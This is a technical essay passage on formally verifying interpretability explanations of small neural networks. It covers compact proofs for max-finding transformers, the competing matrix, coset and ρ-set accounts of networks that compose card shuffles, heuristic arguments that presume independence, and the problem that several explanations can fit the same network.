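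Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each consists of a program that calculates a bound from a network's weights, and a general argument that the bound never exceeds the network's real accuracy. The table shows four of them, and its last column gives the number of values someone would still have to observe to describe the network's behaviour fully.

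| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Try every input** | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| **Split the network into its separate paths** | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| **Also use the attention pattern** | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| **The same, without a trick for combining worst cases** | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Because of how these networks are designed, the second proof can show that a network gets 12, 50, 30, 20 right by checking only simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

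The shorter proofs save work by considering parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose two quantities both depend on y. When y is 0, the first is −10 and the second is 0, and when y is 1, they swap values. Their total is always −10, but adding the lowest value of each gives −20, because this takes y to be 0 for the first quantity and 1 for the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the part of the second quantity that depends mainly on y into the first before looking for the worst case. That doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of calculation.

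The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where that pattern was more dominant. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no really new insight into the networks.

### Shuffling cards

Networks that combine shuffles provide a better test, because researchers had already published two conflicting explanations of them. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify the equivalent single shuffle, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles the group S₅, and the numbers in modular addition also form a group.

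Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices. One can represent every shuffle by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

trace of M(a) M(b) M(c⁻¹)

M(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the matrices that mattered most in the main network, this score is the number of cards that c puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

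In that network, these scores and a simpler score for whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps explained 84.8% of the variation in the output. Removing the product of the main matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts classed as noise in this explanation of the network did not worsen its performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the odd-or-even part. They argued that each neuron helps determine where one card ends up. In their example, places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place p, and the second fills place 1 with the card from place q. The neuron receives the value of q minus the value of p. This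 difference is zero exactly when p and q are the same place, which means the two shuffles together move the card from place 5 to place 1. A rectified unit turns negative differences into zero, so other neurons have to handle those. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which of these moves happen is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

The shuffles that move a card from one given place to another form a coset, so Stander and colleagues called these coset circuits. When they removed the neurons that did not follow any coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also tested changes that should or should not matter if the account is right. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' contributions did no harm, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing each rectified unit with an absolute value lowered the loss, which they considered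 a very strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict.

They also showed that most of the evidence for matrices fitted their own account. For example, if the matrix score counts the cards in the right place, a network that tracks cards one at a time will produce similar output scores without multiplying any matrices.

### A third explanation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. All 25 neurons in a circuit use the same set of place values, and the output layer combines the neurons in a particular way.

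To see how this works, take any candidate answer and consider each card in turn. The first shuffle moves the card to some place p. The candidate says where the card ends up, and the second shuffle fills that final place from some place q. If v stands for a place's value, the candidate's score is

constant − sum over the five cards of max(0, v(q) − v(p))

For the right answer, p and q are the same for every card, so the network subtracts nothing. For a wrong answer, they differ for at least two cards. Because p and q each take every place once, the five differences add up to zero, so at least one must be positive. The network then subtracts something from every wrong answer. With Stander's values, the closest wrong answers are 2 points behind the right one.

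This account explains both earlier findings. Each neuron's input depends only on where one card comes from or goes to, which produces the coset pattern. The matrix pattern appears because the matrices describe how shuffles rearrange the places. Wu and colleagues picture the places as five evenly spaced vectors, which they call a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the matrices.

The account also explains two observations that had puzzled people. First, replacing max(0, v(q) − v(p)) with an absolute value increases the gap from 2 to 4, because the differences add up to zero and the change therefore doubles what the network subtracts. Second, Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks tended to learn one type of 4 × 4 matrix rather than another, although the two seemed equally complicated. The first type needs a set of 5 vectors and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, whereas the second needs 10 vectors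 and so at least 100 neurons, out of only 128 in the networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

### What the proofs settled

A real network's weights never match an explanation exactly, so a proof has to allow for the mismatch. Wu and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score in the ideal network.
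3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could reduce that gap.
4. Count a question as proven if the gap is larger than the possible reduction.

For example, if the gap is 2 and the mismatch could reduce it by at most 1.5, the real network must get the question right. If the mismatch could reduce it by 2.5, the question doesn't count, even if the network gets it right.

The ρ-set account shortens the second step. Every question produces the same list of scores, with the candidates in a different order, so running the ideal network once gives the gap for all 14,400 questions. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared the results with trying every question:

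| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| **Try every question** | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| **Coset explanation** | 0% | Not given |
| **ρ-set explanation, all 100 networks** | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| **ρ-set explanation, the 55 networks that met its conditions** | 91.7% | Not given |

The coset explanation failed because it doesn't specify which values the neurons should use or how the output layer should combine them, so the proof had to cover the worst case for both. The ideal network still gave the right answer the highest score, but the possible mismatch between the ideal and actual networks was much larger than the gap between the top two scores.

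Wu and colleagues did not build a proof from the matrix explanation. That explanation treats the multiplication step as a black box, and without knowing how a step works, there is no obvious way to avoid checking its cases one by one. They therefore compared only two of the three explanations, though the missing step is itself a weakness of the matrix explanation.

The average of 50.4% for the ρ-set explanation is misleading, because the proofs gave close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proofs failed didn't meet a condition of the explanation. In some, different neurons used different sets of values, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and Stander described, so checking for those properties could not have revealed the difference.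 Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand the other networks when they tried to prove something about them and failed.

They also repeated Stander's experiments on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset method because 53 is prime, so the numbers don't divide into suitable cosets. The changes still had the same effects. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both did no harm, and switching to absolute values lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. Stander's original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have counted against it.

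A low bound, in contrast, is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that a less pessimistic proof might have derived a higher bound from the coset account, and that turning an informal explanation into a bound requires informal judgement. Their proofs played no part in the first stage of the discovery. Wu and colleagues guessed one relation between the weights by analogy with modular addition, then found the others by looking for patterns and measuring how well they fitted. Overall, the case strongly supports the usefulness claim. It also gives some support to the shape claim, because two explanations that experts had tested carefully turned out to lack necessary conditions or steps.

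### Presuming independence

Proofs become much harder when an explanation leaves many small errors. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

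This happens because errors usually cancel out partly, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 0.01. They add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up. They suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

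The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that funded their project, has been trying to formalise such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, calls the reasoning behind the estimates heuristic arguments. The basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

Suppose a network has two features, A and B, each active on 10% of inputs, and it makes a dangerous mistake when both are active. A proof that uses only these two figures can't narrow the answer down further than somewhere between 0% and 10%. Presuming independence gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Now suppose someone studies the weights and finds that both features respond to some of the same words. The estimate becomes

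P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the features occur together than they would by chance. If it is 0.02, the estimate rises from 1% to 3%.

The same method works with more features. If a third feature is also active on 10% of inputs, the first estimate that all three are active together is 0.1%. Including the covariance between A and B raises it to 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3%. This still assumes that the third feature is independent of the other two, which can also be revised later. Christiano, Neyman and Xu use joint cumulants, which extend covariance to any number of variables.

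Heuristic arguments are close to what Wentworth called informal mathematical arguments. Their assumptions are explicit, and people can replace one without starting again. But unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can lead to a conclusion that someone later has to withdraw. It can also mislead if people report correlations selectively. Someone who looked only for reasons why features occur together would keep pushing the estimate up.

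Mathematicians already reason like this. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites Terence Tao, who used the presumption of independence to argue that the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, is probably true. But they lack a general rule for combining such arguments. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties a good estimator should have, and left open whether any estimator has them all. Later work has studied two natural requirements. The estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should be consistent with anything people have proved.

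*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to simple layered networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs, but making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many inputs. The paper instead calculates the average from the weights, which it calls mechanistic estimation, and reports that this is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. It leaves open whether the method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

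Trained networks are harder, because training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. The paper suggests that finding this structure will probably require access to the network's training history. If so, researchers may need to know something about how training selected the network even to predict how it behaves on average. That would bring the question of how a network works closer to Wentworth's question of why training produced it.

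### When too many explanations pass

Formal tests can rule out bad explanations and still leave more than one candidate. For example, a network could compute whether exactly one of x and y is true by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for x without y, check for y without x, and accept either. The two methods always give the same answer, so only evidence about the inside of the network could show which one it uses.

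Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such evidence is enough. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, and made them so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. They found more than one acceptable explanation in every kind of test:

- Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour on their own.
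- A single part could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network's response to internal changes.
- A single algorithm could match in several different places inside the network.

The last two results are about causal abstraction, a formal version of the experiments that swapped Texas for California. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

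The result of this test depends heavily on which maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the map is unrestricted. One condition is that different inputs always produce different internal states. Each state then contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. In experiments, such maps gave an almost perfect match even for untrained networks with random weights. The maps also worked on inputs that the researchers had not used to find them, which suggests that the match was not just overfitting.

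The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The paper recommends linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features as directions, which many researchers believe is common. The swaps in the previous section used fixed directions, so the theorem doesn't undermine them. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can produce false matches by combining causally unrelated features to imitate the one a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, a map that was linear after a rotation made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. A false match doesn't show that the real feature is absent, since the network may represent it in a way the map can't capture.

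Compact proofs give some protection against overcomplicated maps, because every calculation in the map makes the proof longer. But two different explanations could lead to equally short proofs of the same bound. Either explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know that the network is accurate, but an engineer who wants to predict the effect of changing part of the network may get a different prediction from each.

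### How far the methods have scaled

None of these formal methods has come close to explaining a whole language model. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer, on a task they could describe in one sentence. The shuffling networks had one hidden layer, and the ρ-set explanation did worse on some related tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on only the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps, 78% of the networks did not meet its conditions. Wu and colleagues also failed to get useful bounds on the loss, which depends on how confident a network is as well as whether it is right.

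People have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models. The paper studies crosscoders, which pick out features shared by several layers of a network, and argues that they suit compact proofs better than tools that handle each layer separately.

With heuristic arguments, researchers don't have to rule out every bad combination of errors, but they still have to find the correlations that matter. The 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. Nobody can check them all, so researchers would need a way to choose which pairs to examine.
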